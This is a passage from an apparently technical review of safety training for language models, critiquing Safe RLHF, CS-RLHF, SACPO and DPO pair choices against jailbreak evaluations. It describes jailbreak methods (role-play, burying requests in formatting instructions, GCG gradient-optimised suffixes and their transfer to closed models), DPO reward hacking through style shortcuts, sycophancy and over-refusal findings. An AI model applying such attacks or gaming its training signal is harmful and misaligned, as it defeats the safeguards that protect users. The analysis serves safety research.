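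Dai and colleagues sorted the successful attacks into four types. In the first, the model refused but included harmful information in the refusal, or gave the information and then condemned it. The second used role-play or an assumed situation. The third asked the model to list the advantages of something harmful, and the fourth hid the harmful request among other instructions, such as formatting requirements. They attribute the last three to language models' general tendency to follow instructions.

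Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 were each trained on attacks against the previous Beaver model. This fills a gap in the HH data, whose harmlessness comparisons came almost entirely from attacks on a model without preference training. The published examples show Beaver-v3 refusing requests that had succeeded against an earlier Beaver, which is good evidence that the training fixed known weaknesses.

The test set had three parts: prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that the team had kept out of training, and 10% of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. This makes it more demanding than a list of plain harmful questions. But the red-team prompts targeted Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2. Beaver-v3 was tested on them as a fixed list, and many resembled prompts it had trained on. The reported result does not include any attacks designed against Beaver-v3 itself.

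Crowdworkers labelled the answers, so the large drop from 53.08% to 2.45% was measured without the cost model used in training. But the 2.45% covers all three parts of the test set, so the failure rate on the red-team prompts could be much higher. If those prompts made up a tenth of the set and accounted for every failure, Beaver-v3 would have failed on about a quarter of them.

In pairwise comparisons, human judges rated Beaver-v3 237.98 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for harmlessness (equivalent to a win rate of about 80%) and 363.86 points above it for helpfulness (about 89%). GPT-4's judgments gave a similar harmlessness gain of 268.31 points (about 82%) but a smaller helpfulness gain of 244.91 points (about 80%).

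Dai and colleagues also trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds, to score new models quickly. It agreed with the safety labels on 85.83% of test answers. That is accurate enough to show that Beaver-v3's answers became safer, but not to measure a failure rate of 2.45%. If the cost model erred equally often on safe and unsafe answers, it would flag about 16% of Beaver-v3's answers as unsafe, most of them wrongly. The first round's cost model reached 95.62% on its own test data, while those of the second and third rounds reached only 84.54% and 85.88%, possibly because answers from a safety-trained model are harder to classify.

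All of this concerns single questions, and Dai and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

### A rival diagnosis

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that Safe RLHF remains vulnerable to jailbreaks because of how it scores harm and enforces the limit on it. The paper's method, CS-RLHF, keeps the reward model and most of the training procedure but replaces the cost model and the multiplier.

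Pandit and colleagues object mainly to the cost model learning from pairs of answers. When annotators compare two harmless answers, they have to rank one as more harmful, and the ranking loss pushes its cost up. Five answers to one question produce ten pairs but only five safety labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of answers. In their example, a very safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and annotators always rank a second safe answer as slightly more harmful. They calculate that with five answers, the optimal cost for the second is about +0.1, which counts as unsafe even though the answer was labeled safe.

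That calculation doesn't match Safe RLHF's formula. In the loss given above, each pair includes the labels of both its answers, so an answer's label counts once for every ranking the answer takes part in. With equal numbers of ranking and label terms, the best cost *C₂* for the second answer satisfies

$$\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(C_1 - C_2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}C_1 = -0.45$$

The answer stays on the safe side however many pairs there are, but the rankings pull it closer to the border. Because of that pull, and because a real cost model also has to judge answers it has never seen, the model can still misclassify safe answers, though the toy case doesn't prove that it must.

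A second numerical example in the same paper is meant to show Safe RLHF penalising a correct ordering, but it has the two answers the wrong way round. Safe RLHF's cost loss puts the more harmful answer first, and in that order the example's ranking loss is about 0.03, which is almost no penalty.

The other objection is empirical. Pandit and colleagues find that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words regardless of their meaning. In one of their examples, it marked a firm refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called the requested tactic dangerous and unethical. A training signal with this fault would discourage answers that a developer wants.

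Their replacement is a binary classifier, which they built by fine-tuning the last six layers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat on 2,500 question-answer pairs. People labelled an answer unsafe if it contained information that could assist misuse, whatever the user seemed to intend. The classifier gives each answer a cost between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold between safe and unsafe.

This is close to the design that Dai and colleagues found inferior, though the two groups used different data and base models. Pandit and colleagues started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which its developer had already trained for safety, while Safe RLHF's cost model started from the plain LLaMA-7B. Some of the improvement that Pandit and colleagues report may therefore come from a better starting model.

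### A fixed penalty and another average

CS-RLHF also drops the adjustable multiplier. It maximises

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\theta),\, 0\}$$

with λ fixed, at 20 in the main experiments. The penalty is zero while the average cost is within the limit and grows in proportion to any excess. This differs from the fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tested, which went on rewarding lower cost even after the model had met the limit.

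Pandit and colleagues criticise multiplier-based training because its guarantee holds only on average over the course of training, so the final model may break the limit. They also write that guarantees for each case are essential against jailbreaks. Their own theorem solves the first problem because it applies to the final model, but it limits only that model's average cost over prompts and answers, so it doesn't provide a guarantee for each case. They acknowledge that the objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)".

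An average can hide even more unsafe answers on a scale from 0 to 1 than in Safe RLHF. If safe answers score 0.05 and unsafe ones 0.95, a model meets an average limit of 0.5 when half its answers are unsafe. Training is stricter in practice because it checks the average of each small batch of answers, so a bad batch triggers the penalty even if the overall average is acceptable.

The theorem also allows the best solution's average cost to exceed the limit by up to *R_max*/λ, where *R_max* is the largest possible reward. With λ at 20, that margin is 0.05 if rewards never exceed 1, but 0.5 if they can reach 10. With a limit of 0.5, a margin of 0.5 would allow every answer to be as harmful as the scale permits. The proof also assumes that rewards are non-negative, and the margin doubles if they can be negative. Pandit and colleagues say that their algorithm does not use *R_max*, and they chose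 λ by experiment.

"Certifiable" in CS-RLHF's name refers to a bound on a classifier's average score. The bound applies to the best solution to the training problem, which reinforcement learning may not find. It does not guarantee that a model will resist any particular jailbreak, so the case for CS-RLHF's robustness rests on experiments.

### The 120 jailbreak prompts

Pandit and colleagues collected about 3,680 question-answer pairs, used 2,500 to train their cost model and kept the rest for testing. They took 120 jailbreak prompts from the test portion. The Safe RLHF model answered 22 of them safely, and CS-RLHF answered 106 safely.

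The judge was CS-RLHF's own cost model. CS-RLHF had been trained against that model's scores, so it could have learned to produce unsafe answers that the model passes as safe, while Safe RLHF had been trained against a different one. In a larger sample, an expert checked answers that the judge had passed as safe and found 56 of 898 from CS-RLHF unsafe, and 72 of 786 from Safe RLHF. At those rates, about seven of CS-RLHF's 106 passes would also be unsafe, along with two of Safe RLHF's 22. The judge had already marked 14 CS-RLHF answers and 98 Safe RLHF answers unsafe, so the totals would rise to about 21 and 100, and the gap would narrow only slightly.

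False alarms could matter more, but Pandit and colleagues report the expert's verdicts only for answers that a cost model had passed, not for those it had rejected. The check therefore can't show how many of the 98 answers were really harmful.

The prompts also favoured CS-RLHF because they came from the same collection as its cost model's training data and covered the same kinds of request, such as fictional settings and indirect questions. Safe RLHF had no comparable preparation for this collection, though 550 of the 3,680 pairs came from its own dataset.

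At least one prompt, the example printed in the main text, was not a jailbreak in the usual sense. It asks how to launder money through a business, with no role-play, disguise or other trick. The Safe RLHF model said this was illegal and then described ways to do it, which is the first of the four failure types that Dai and colleagues had found in their own red-teaming. If many of the 120 prompts were like this one, the test measured failures on plain harmful requests as much as resistance to attack.

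CS-RLHF's answer to the same question begins with the false claim that laundering money through a business is impossible, but it counts as safe. Another of its printed answers claims that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. A model can do well on this measure by denying that harmful acts are possible, which is similar to the evasiveness that helped rejection sampling in Anthropic's red-teaming.

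### A cost model that rejects almost everything

In the test on 1,000 prompts, the Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of the Safe RLHF model's answers safe. CS-RLHF's cost model rated 786 of them safe, and an expert agreed on 714 of those. Taken at face value, these results mean that Safe RLHF was trained with a cost model that rated about nine in ten of its answers harmful.

Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data. The Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, far below the 85.83% that Dai and colleagues reported for their unified model.

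An independent test by Liu and colleagues suggests the opposite. They ran the published Beaver-v1 on 2,000 BeaverTails test prompts, with five answers to each, and scored the answers with a released cost model from the same project. The average cost was −11.64, and most answers scored below zero, meaning safe. The prompts differed from those in the rival's test, but a cost model that rejects 90% of answers could hardly produce this distribution.

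A mismatched threshold is a likely explanation for why the cost model caught every harmful answer but rejected most harmless ones. Safe RLHF's costs have no fixed range and use zero as the threshold, yet the example scores that Pandit and colleagues print for its cost model lie between 0 and 1, so the costs must have been converted. If the conversion put the threshold too low, it would produce this pattern. One harmless answer, about passing the time at an airport, received 0.586.

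The threshold can't explain everything, because moving it doesn't change which of two responses scores higher. A refusal to discuss where to commit a murder scored 0.985, while an answer that the human labeller considered unsafe scored 0.839. Either the cost model does react to words such as "harm" and "violence", or something else went wrong, such as the text being in a format the model hadn't been trained on.

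The fault, if there was one, doesn't directly affect the 98 unsafe answers, because the other cost model scored those. It could still affect the comparison if the Safe RLHF model was trained on the same faulty scores. Pandit and colleagues don't say which Beaver model they tested, and in some experiments they trained the Safe RLHF version themselves. Results for a weak reproduction, or for Beaver-v1, which had no red-team training, would be little evidence of how Beaver-v3 performs.

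### What human judges found

The appendices to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* include several tests that don't depend on the CS-RLHF cost model as judge. One uses JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests in ten categories, with WildGuard, a safety classifier built by other researchers, as a second judge.

| Test | Judge | Unsafe answers, Safe RLHF | Unsafe answers, CS-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
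| 120 jailbreak prompts | CS-RLHF's cost model | 98 (81.7%) | 14 (11.7%) |
| 200 JailbreakBench prompts | People | 86 (43.0%) | 17 (8.5%) |
| The same 200 prompts | WildGuard | 47.0% | 6.5% |
| Random prompts from the paper's own test set | People | 36.0% | 6.4% |
| 80 prompts, best of ten answers to each | One expert | 31 (38.8%) | 4 (5.0%) |
| Five conversations of several turns | People | 3 | 2 |

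These results support the claim that CS-RLHF gave fewer harmful answers than the Safe RLHF model it was tested against. Human and WildGuard ratings nearly matched on JailbreakBench, where the gap between the two models was large in most categories. For malware and hacking, failures fell from 12 of 20 with Safe RLHF to 2 of 20 with CS-RLHF. The categories are too small to compare with one another, and five conversations are too few to show anything about multi-turn attacks.

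The human figures for Safe RLHF are about half the 82% from the cost model, but still many times the 2.45% that Dai and colleagues reported. Part of that difference may come from the model version, and part from the labelling rule, since CS-RLHF's dataset treats any potentially useful information as unsafe. The rest would be failures that the Beaver test set missed.

It is less clear whether those failures show weakness under attack. The ten categories of 20 prompts match the layout of JailbreakBench's basic list, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, all plainly worded. The benchmark's jailbreaks are in a separate collection. If Pandit and colleagues used the basic list, their JailbreakBench result comes from a static evaluation, not an adversarial one. Half the prompts would also be requests that a model should answer, so the failure rate on the harmful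 half could be nearly twice the reported figure.

Two further comparisons on JailbreakBench separate the effects of the two changes. People judged 57.0% of Safe RLHF's answers safe. The share rose to 67.5% with the original cost model and the new fixed penalty, to 71.0% with the new cost model and the original multiplier, and to 91.5% with both changes. The pattern was similar on the paper's own prompts. Each change helped somewhat on its own, but most of the improvement appeared only when they were combined, and the paper's theory doesn't predict so large a combined effect.

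### Head-to-head comparisons and SACPO

In the largest human evaluation, people directly compared the two models' answers to 1,172 prompts. CS-RLHF won on harmlessness 677 times, lost 455 times and tied 40 times, a win rate of 0.595 with ties counted as half. Its lead of 66.6 Elo points is much smaller than the 238 points that separated Beaver-v3 from Alpaca-7B. Its win rate on helpfulness was 0.544.

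This does not fit well with the failure rates in the table. Suppose 36.0% of Safe RLHF's answers and 6.4% of CS-RLHF's were unsafe on these prompts, as in the human test on a random selection from the same dataset. On at least 347 of the 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF would then have given a safe answer where Safe RLHF gave an unsafe one, and it should have won nearly all of those. Safe RLHF would have had to win 455 to 330 on the rest. That could happen if Safe RLHF's refusals were firmer or more careful. Alternatively, the random selection may have been unusually hard for Safe RLHF.

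CS-RLHF's advantage nearly disappears against SACPO (Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization), a 2024 method by Wachi and colleagues. SACPO pursues the same constrained goal by applying DPO in successive stages, without reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues note that SACPO's theory assumes the developer already knows the best value of the Lagrange multiplier.

People preferred CS-RLHF's answers for harmlessness 554 times and SACPO's 509 times, with 109 ties, giving CS-RLHF a win rate of 0.519. A difference of 45 in more than a thousand decided comparisons could easily be due to chance. Against P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO, 948 of the 1,172 comparisons were ties. Pandit and colleagues counted safe answers on these prompts and found 922 from SACPO and 919 from CS-RLHF. CS-RLHF led on helpfulness, with win rates of 0.600 against SACPO and 0.574 against P-SACPO.

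SACPO reached this level of harmlessness without CS-RLHF's cost model or fixed penalty, so developers don't need either one to improve on Safe RLHF, even if CS-RLHF does improve on it. The prompts included jailbreaks, but the paper reports only one result for the whole set, so it's unclear whether the tie would hold on the jailbreaks alone.

### The missing comparison with Alpaca-7B

None of these tests isolates the effect of the jailbreak, which would require giving a model the same harmful requests with and without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses this design on current models. Across all systems and attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% under jailbreak. But three systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to the attack prompts than to the plain ones. A jailbreak prompt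 therefore isn't necessarily harder for a particular model to answer safely, and testing the plain version too is necessary to find out whether it is.

For Safe RLHF, the plain version of the prompts matters because Beaver-v1 sometimes failed without any attack. Liu and colleagues published sample answers in which it gave a list of steps in response to a direct question about smuggling goods across a border and, in another case, argued that men make better leaders. These selected examples don't show how often Beaver-v1 failed, but they make it risky to attribute every failure on the 120 prompts to jailbreaking.

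Measuring how much of the harmlessness gain survived would also require Alpaca-7B's results on the same prompts. Pandit and colleagues plotted its answers in a chart but didn't report how many were unsafe. Even without that count, if 98 of Safe RLHF's 120 answers were unsafe, its training lowered the unsafe share on those prompts by at most 18 percentage points, compared with about 51 points on the Beaver test set. The human verdicts on JailbreakBench, with 43% unsafe, allow a gain of up to 57 points, so by those verdicts the whole gain could have survived.

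## How the choice of answer pairs changes attack success after DPO

DPO has no cost model, so everything it teaches a model about harm comes from the stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers can take those answers from people, from a stronger model or from the model they are training. In *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 10% of test requests after training on pairs of its own answers, and to 53% after training on the same prompts with preferred answers from GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model. The paper calls this a jailbreaking test, but the requests seem to have contained no jailbreak.

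### Seven sources of answers

The experiment used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples, half from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then ran DPO on the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts each time, changing only where the answers came from.

Three of the seven recipes always used the model's own answer as the rejected one and took the preferred answer from the dataset's human-preferred answers, GPT-4o or a larger open model. Three others paired the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest in a set, which came from the model itself, the six models in the study, or eleven models including GPT-4o and four larger open ones. The seventh recipe used the dataset's human-labelled pairs unchanged.

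Each model answered the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted towards the attack success rate (ASR). Wang and colleagues also applied a keyword rule, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Preferred and rejected answers | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mean of six models | Mean by keyword rule |
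|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own | 10% | 3% | 29% | 14% | 54% |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 25% | 5% | 39% | 22% | 36% |
| Human-labelled pairs | 22% | 25% | 41% | 26% | 74% |
| Best and worst from six models | 39% | 17% | 40% | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's over the model's own | 53% | 52% | 66% | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's over the model's own | 47% | 62% | 68% | 55% | 85% |
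| Human-preferred over the model's own | 51% | 56% | 68% | 57% | 86% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest ASR on all six models, as scored by GPT-4o. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 17% for a measured 10%, and about 43% to 63% for a measured 53%, so chance can't explain the contrast on Llama-2-7B. It could explain some of the smaller gaps, such as the one on Qwen-2-7B, where self-generated pairs gave 27% and the eleven-model pool gave 30%. But the pool gave a higher ASR on every model, by 2 to 15 points, which suggests a real difference, though the paper gives only one result per model and recipe.

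Wang and colleagues repeated the training with 10,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF and again found that self-generated pairs produced the safest models, so the finding doesn't depend on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. They published these results only as a bar chart, without the numbers.

The usual advice for improving general ability is the opposite. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose maths and coding improved when it was trained to prefer answers from a 32-billion-parameter model over those from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between recipes on five general benchmarks and concluded that the problem is specific to safety. But those benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense, and DPO may barely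 affect scores on them, whichever answer pairs are used.

### A test without an attack

Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023 along with a method for computing suffixes that make a safety-trained model comply. AdvBench's requests are ordinary instructions, and the attack is the suffix added to them. Wang and colleagues report giving the models the first 100 requests but mention no suffix, role-play or rewording. The only example they print is a direct request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities.

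This makes the test a static evaluation, so its ASR measures how often the model gives harmful answers without an attack. The results show that safety training on 10,000 prompts can fail to carry over to plain requests from another source. For a developer, that is at least as worrying as a jailbreak, because users can get harmful answers just by asking. But the experiment gives no evidence on whether the advantage of self-generated pairs would last under attack.

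The paper also doesn't report the models' ASR before DPO. Llama-2-7B's 53% could be lower or higher than its original rate, so it is unclear whether DPO made the model safer even without an attack. *SafeEvo* (2026), a study of how safety training changes models, reports ASR before and after its own DPO runs. On AdvBench, ASR fell from 52.88% to 12.69% for Llama-3-8B, from 30.00% to 5.58% for Mistral-7B-v0.1, and from 7.50% to 0.19% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Even before DPO, the Qwen model's ASR was below the 29% that Wang and colleagues measured after their best recipe, so absolute rates from the two studies are not comparable.

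The Qwen model in *SafeEvo* also refused more harmless requests, with its refusal rate rising from 5.2% to 34.8% on XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution. Wang and colleagues did not test for this, so some of the safety of their self-generated recipe could come from refusing too much.

The ranking changes under the keyword rule, where the eleven-model pool ties with self-generated pairs on Llama-3.1-8B and beats them on the other five models. On Llama-2-7B, the contrast between self-generated and GPT-4o pairs disappears, at 66% and 64% ASR. The wording of refusals may explain part of this. In the published example, the model trained on the eleven-model pool begins its refusal with "Sorry", while the one trained on its own answers calls the instruction inappropriate for the platform. A keyword list can easily miss less common wording. For Mistral-7B-v0.1 trained on the six-model pool,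 ASR is 89% under the keyword rule and 3% when GPT-4o is the judge.

GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide, but they measure a model's willingness to comply more than how useful its answer would be for causing harm. When asked for an exploit script, Llama-2-7B trained on human-labelled pairs gave a general description of what such a script does, without any code, and GPT-4o still scored the answer 5.

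### Low loss and a possible shortcut

Wang and colleagues think the worst recipes fail because the preferred and rejected answers are too easy to tell apart. The DPO loss starts at 0.69 for every pair because the model and its reference copy start out identical. With GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. With self-generated pairs, it stayed fairly high and declined slowly, even though this recipe produced the safer model.

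Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier, which combines weighted features of a text into one score, to separate preferred from rejected answers. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all preferred answers close to 1 and nearly all rejected answers close to 0. On self-generated pairs, the scores overlapped. If preferred and rejected answers differ consistently in style, a model can reduce its DPO loss by writing more like GPT-4o and less like itself, without learning what to refuse. They call this reward hacking.

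A very small change in style would be enough to reduce the loss to 0.01. Training used β = 0.1, so a loss that low requires the log-probability of the preferred answer to rise by about 46 relative to that of the rejected one. If each answer has 200 tokens (the word pieces that a model writes one at a time), the model can produce that difference by making each token about 12% more probable in the preferred answer and about 11% less probable in the rejected one.

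A low loss also does not mean that the model will produce anything like the preferred answer. If GPT-4o's answer had a log-probability of −300 under the reference model, the same change would raise it to −277, and the model would still almost never write it.

Across all six models and seven recipes, the attack success rate was lowest when the classifier had moderate difficulty separating the answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that answers that are very hard to separate may differ too little in safety or have contradictory labels. But the recipes also differ in other ways, so this pattern doesn't show that separability causes the failures.

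High separability doesn't prove that the difference is stylistic, either. A refusal and a set of burglary instructions are easy to tell apart, and safety training should teach that difference.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, provide more direct evidence of a style shortcut, though on general tasks. They studied DPO data in which one fixed model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one. Suppose a feature unrelated to quality, such as bullet points, appears in a share *p_c* of the preferred model's answers and *p_r* of the other's. Someone who looks only at that feature, and guesses when it doesn't separate the pair, will identify the preferred answer with accuracy

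$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the preferred answers come from a model that uses bullet points in 80% of its answers, and the rejected ones from a model that uses them in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer with 75% accuracy. Collecting more pairs from the same two models won't reduce that accuracy. When one model writes both answers, preferred and rejected answers contain bullet points equally often unless the judge favours them, so bullet points don't help identify the preferred answer. This agrees with the broad ranking in *More is Less*, where fixed pairings did worst, pools did better and self-generated pairs did best.

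In two sets of answers to maths problems, a classifier that saw only formatting and other style features, excluding length, distinguished preferred from rejected answers with AUROCs of 83% and 100%. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random preferred answer above a random rejected one, so guessing would give 50%. Models trained on fixed pairs ranked far more of their training pairs correctly than models trained on judged answers from many models, but they did worse on benchmarks. A small OLMo model's average benchmark score rose by 4.80 points with the judged data and fell by 0.14 with fixed pairs.

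That result also weakens the claim that the problem is specific to safety. Curci and colleagues' benchmarks included instruction-following, maths and coding, which require the model to write an answer. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge improved the average for three of the four models they trained, compared with fixed pairs. This supports their explanation, but they didn't remove the style features and retrain, so they haven't shown directly that those features caused the problem.

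### Controls for length, format and relevance

Wang and colleagues tried removing particular cues from their data, using the recipe that pairs human-preferred answers with the model's own. With this recipe, the starting attack success rate (ASR) was 51% for Llama-2-7B.

| Change to the training pairs | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Match the average length of preferred and rejected answers | 49% |
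| Remove leftover markers, speaker labels and list symbols | 60% |
| Keep only pairs whose answers GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

None of the changes helped much. With 100 requests per test, even the rise to 60% could be due to chance. Length had seemed a plausible cause because the models' own answers to the safety prompts were much longer than the human-preferred ones. On the general dataset, the models' answers were shorter, and the recipes performed equally well.

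These controls rule out the simplest versions of the explanation, in which length, formatting or relevance alone causes the failure. Wang and colleagues appear to have made each change separately, so the model could still have used the remaining cues. They didn't report whether the classifier could still separate the answers after each change. If it could, the model may have learned a shortcut based on subtler features of wording. But if ASR stayed near 50% even when the classifier couldn't separate them, separability would be the wrong explanation.

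### When the model's own answer always loses

The three worst recipes also all reject the model's own answer, even when it is a good refusal. The models had already trained on 50,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples, so they probably refused some of the 10,000 prompts. If a model refused and the human-preferred or GPT-4o answer gave some help, DPO would have trained it to refuse less. In the other four recipes, people or a reward model chose between the answers, and all four had much lower average ASRs.

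The methods section describes versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model recipes in which a reward model chooses the better answer, but the paper reports no results for them. Those results would help separate the effect of the answers' source from the effect of always rejecting the model's own answer. The closest reported comparison is the eleven-model pool, whose average ASR of 22% is slightly lower than the 26% for human-labelled pairs. So answers from several models do not by themselves make DPO unsafe.

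*Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes another way a model can reach a low loss and still behave badly, even without a style shortcut. DPO can reduce its loss mainly by making the rejected answer less probable. The preferred answer can become less probable too, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability then goes to answers that are neither preferred nor rejected in the training data. A model was already likely to give its own answers, so rejecting all of them frees a lot of probability, and the loss does not ensure that it goes to refusals.

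DPO can transfer behaviour as well as style. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate was about 12% before DPO. It rose to 35% after DPO on pairs whose preferred answers came from a large model that often gave in and whose rejected answers came from a small model that rarely did. When the preferred and rejected answers were swapped, the rate fell to 0.6%. The training data contained no clear examples of a model giving in.

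If refusal transfers in the same way, training on GPT-4o's answers should make a model safer whenever GPT-4o refuses more often than the model does. Wang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o or the model refused the training prompts. Those counts would help show whether the model failed to learn refusal from the GPT-4o pairs or whether the pairs contained little about refusal to learn.

### Self-generated pairs can reduce safety

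Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, had already found a case in which DPO on self-generated pairs made models refuse fewer harmful prompts. They sampled two answers from a model for each harmful prompt, preferred refusals to other answers, and used a reward model to choose when both or neither were refusals. After DPO, the share of training prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

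For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. When DPO trains a model to prefer one refusal over a very similar one, it can lower the probability of both, and in these models much of that probability went to harmful answers. Razin and colleagues saw the same effect with single words: training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could make "Yes" more likely. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose answers the model represented most differently prevented the loss of safety and increased refusals, as did training on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models.

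Wang and colleagues probably avoided this problem because their models had less safety training and the reward model picked the best and worst of several answers. Both factors make a pair more likely to contain one safe and one harmful answer. Their suggestion that moderate separability works best is consistent with both studies, but developers can't use it to decide in advance how different the answers should be. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one practical compromise. The model's developers took both answers from the model in training, required a minimum difference in a judge's safety scores, and discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

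Self-generated pairs may also have no effect. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts at DPO on a Brazilian-Portuguese model with one billion parameters, including one with pairs from the model itself and one with about 28,400 harmless and harmful pairs from another group. None of the attempts stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. The report warns developers not to treat a good score on the training pairs as success until they have tested the answers the model writes.

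Some evidence on real jailbreak prompts comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains on good answers alone. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told reasoning models that a prompt was harmful and that they should refuse it, then trained each model on its own answers that passed a safety classifier, with the added instruction removed. On WildJailbreak, a collection that includes jailbreak prompts, the share of harmful answers from Qwen3-4B fell from 43.00% to 7.45%. With three methods that used data from larger models, the share was between 32.95% and 39.65%.

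Those methods also differed in their prompts and training procedures. The classifier that filtered Lee and colleagues' training data was also used to score the test, which may have favoured their method. In a more closely matched comparison, they trained a small DeepSeek model on data that a similarly sized Qwen model had produced in the same way. The DeepSeek model's average safety score, which combines harmful answers with refusals of harmless requests, improved by 14.3 points, compared with about 8 points when it was trained on its own data. Training on its own data preserved its reasoning ability better.

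## Optimised suffixes against models that look equally safe on static tests

Wang and colleagues tested their DPO models on AdvBench requests without optimised suffixes. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, added them and found a large difference between models that had looked almost equally safe. On five static benchmarks, Llama2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, gave no harmful answers, and Saferpaca-7B, which was trained only on supervised examples, averaged 2.10% harmful answers. After 100 steps of suffix search, Saferpaca's ASR had risen by at least 40 percentage points, while Llama2-7B-Chat's had not risen.

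This favours preference training, because Llama2-7B-Chat had some protection that its static score didn't reflect. It is harder to tell whether that protection came from preference training or from everything else Meta did.

### What a computed suffix is and what it needs

An optimised suffix is a short string, 20 tokens long in this study, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with filler text and replaces it one token at a time. GCG chooses which replacements to try using the model's gradient, which estimates how changes to the input would affect the output. It then keeps the replacement that makes the model most likely to begin its answer by agreeing. GCG optimises the suffix on a set of requests at once, so one suffix can work on many of them.

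Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. With an open-weight model, an attacker can optimise the suffix on the target, but an outsider using GCG against a closed model has to rely on a transfer attack. Zou and colleagues had reported that suffixes optimised on small open models also worked on closed ones such as GPT-3.5, which suggested that a search that took little compute could produce an attack on almost any model.

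### How the study measured the effect

Meade and colleagues studied 13 open models. Developers had used RLHF or DPO for safety on six of them, two each from the Gemma, Llama2 and Starling families. The other seven, including Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco, learned mainly from supervised examples, which in some cases were other chatbots' answers. Meade and colleagues also trained several models themselves, including Saferpaca-7B, which they made by fine-tuning the plain Llama2-7B on general instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples.

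All the suffixes came from searches on the same 25 requests, taken from a curated version of AdvBench because 25 requests in the original contain the word "bomb". The researchers ran three searches of up to 24 hours for each model or group of models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified the answers. Its labels agreed fairly well with human judgments on a sample of 256 (Cohen's kappa was 0.72, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

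The main measure was the rise in ASR over the same requests without the suffix, with any fall counted as zero:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max\big\{0,\; \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}\big\}$$

This removes the problem with the 120 jailbreak prompts for Safe RLHF, where nobody could tell how many failures the jailbreaks had caused. However, an ASR that starts high has less room to rise. Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of plain AdvBench requests, so its ASR could rise by at most 68 points. Each average is also based on only 75 answers (25 requests with three suffixes), so one answer moves it by 1.3 points.

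### Refusals are easier to copy than resistance

On the 443 requests in the five static benchmarks, Saferpaca gave six harmful answers and Llama2-7B-Chat gave none. Few developers would expect so small a difference to predict much. One of the benchmarks, drawn from Anthropic's HH data, includes a harmless question about which country the Dutch live in.

Meade and colleagues created DistilLlama2-7B by fine-tuning the plain Llama2-7B on answers written by Llama2-7B-Chat. It copied the chat model's refusals almost perfectly and gave only one harmful answer on the static benchmarks. But its ASR rose by 40 points or more within 100 steps, just as Saferpaca's did. DistilLlama2-7B and Llama2-7B-Chat share a base model and give similar answers to plain requests, so neither the base model nor the static score can explain why the suffixes worked so much faster on DistilLlama2-7B.

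Starling-β, the other preference-trained model in this comparison, also showed no rise after 100 steps. But with longer searches, the average rise reached 29.3 points for Llama2-7B-Chat and 32.0 for Starling-β. Their training made the search slower and less reliable but did not prevent it from succeeding.

### Direct optimisation and the overlap between the groups

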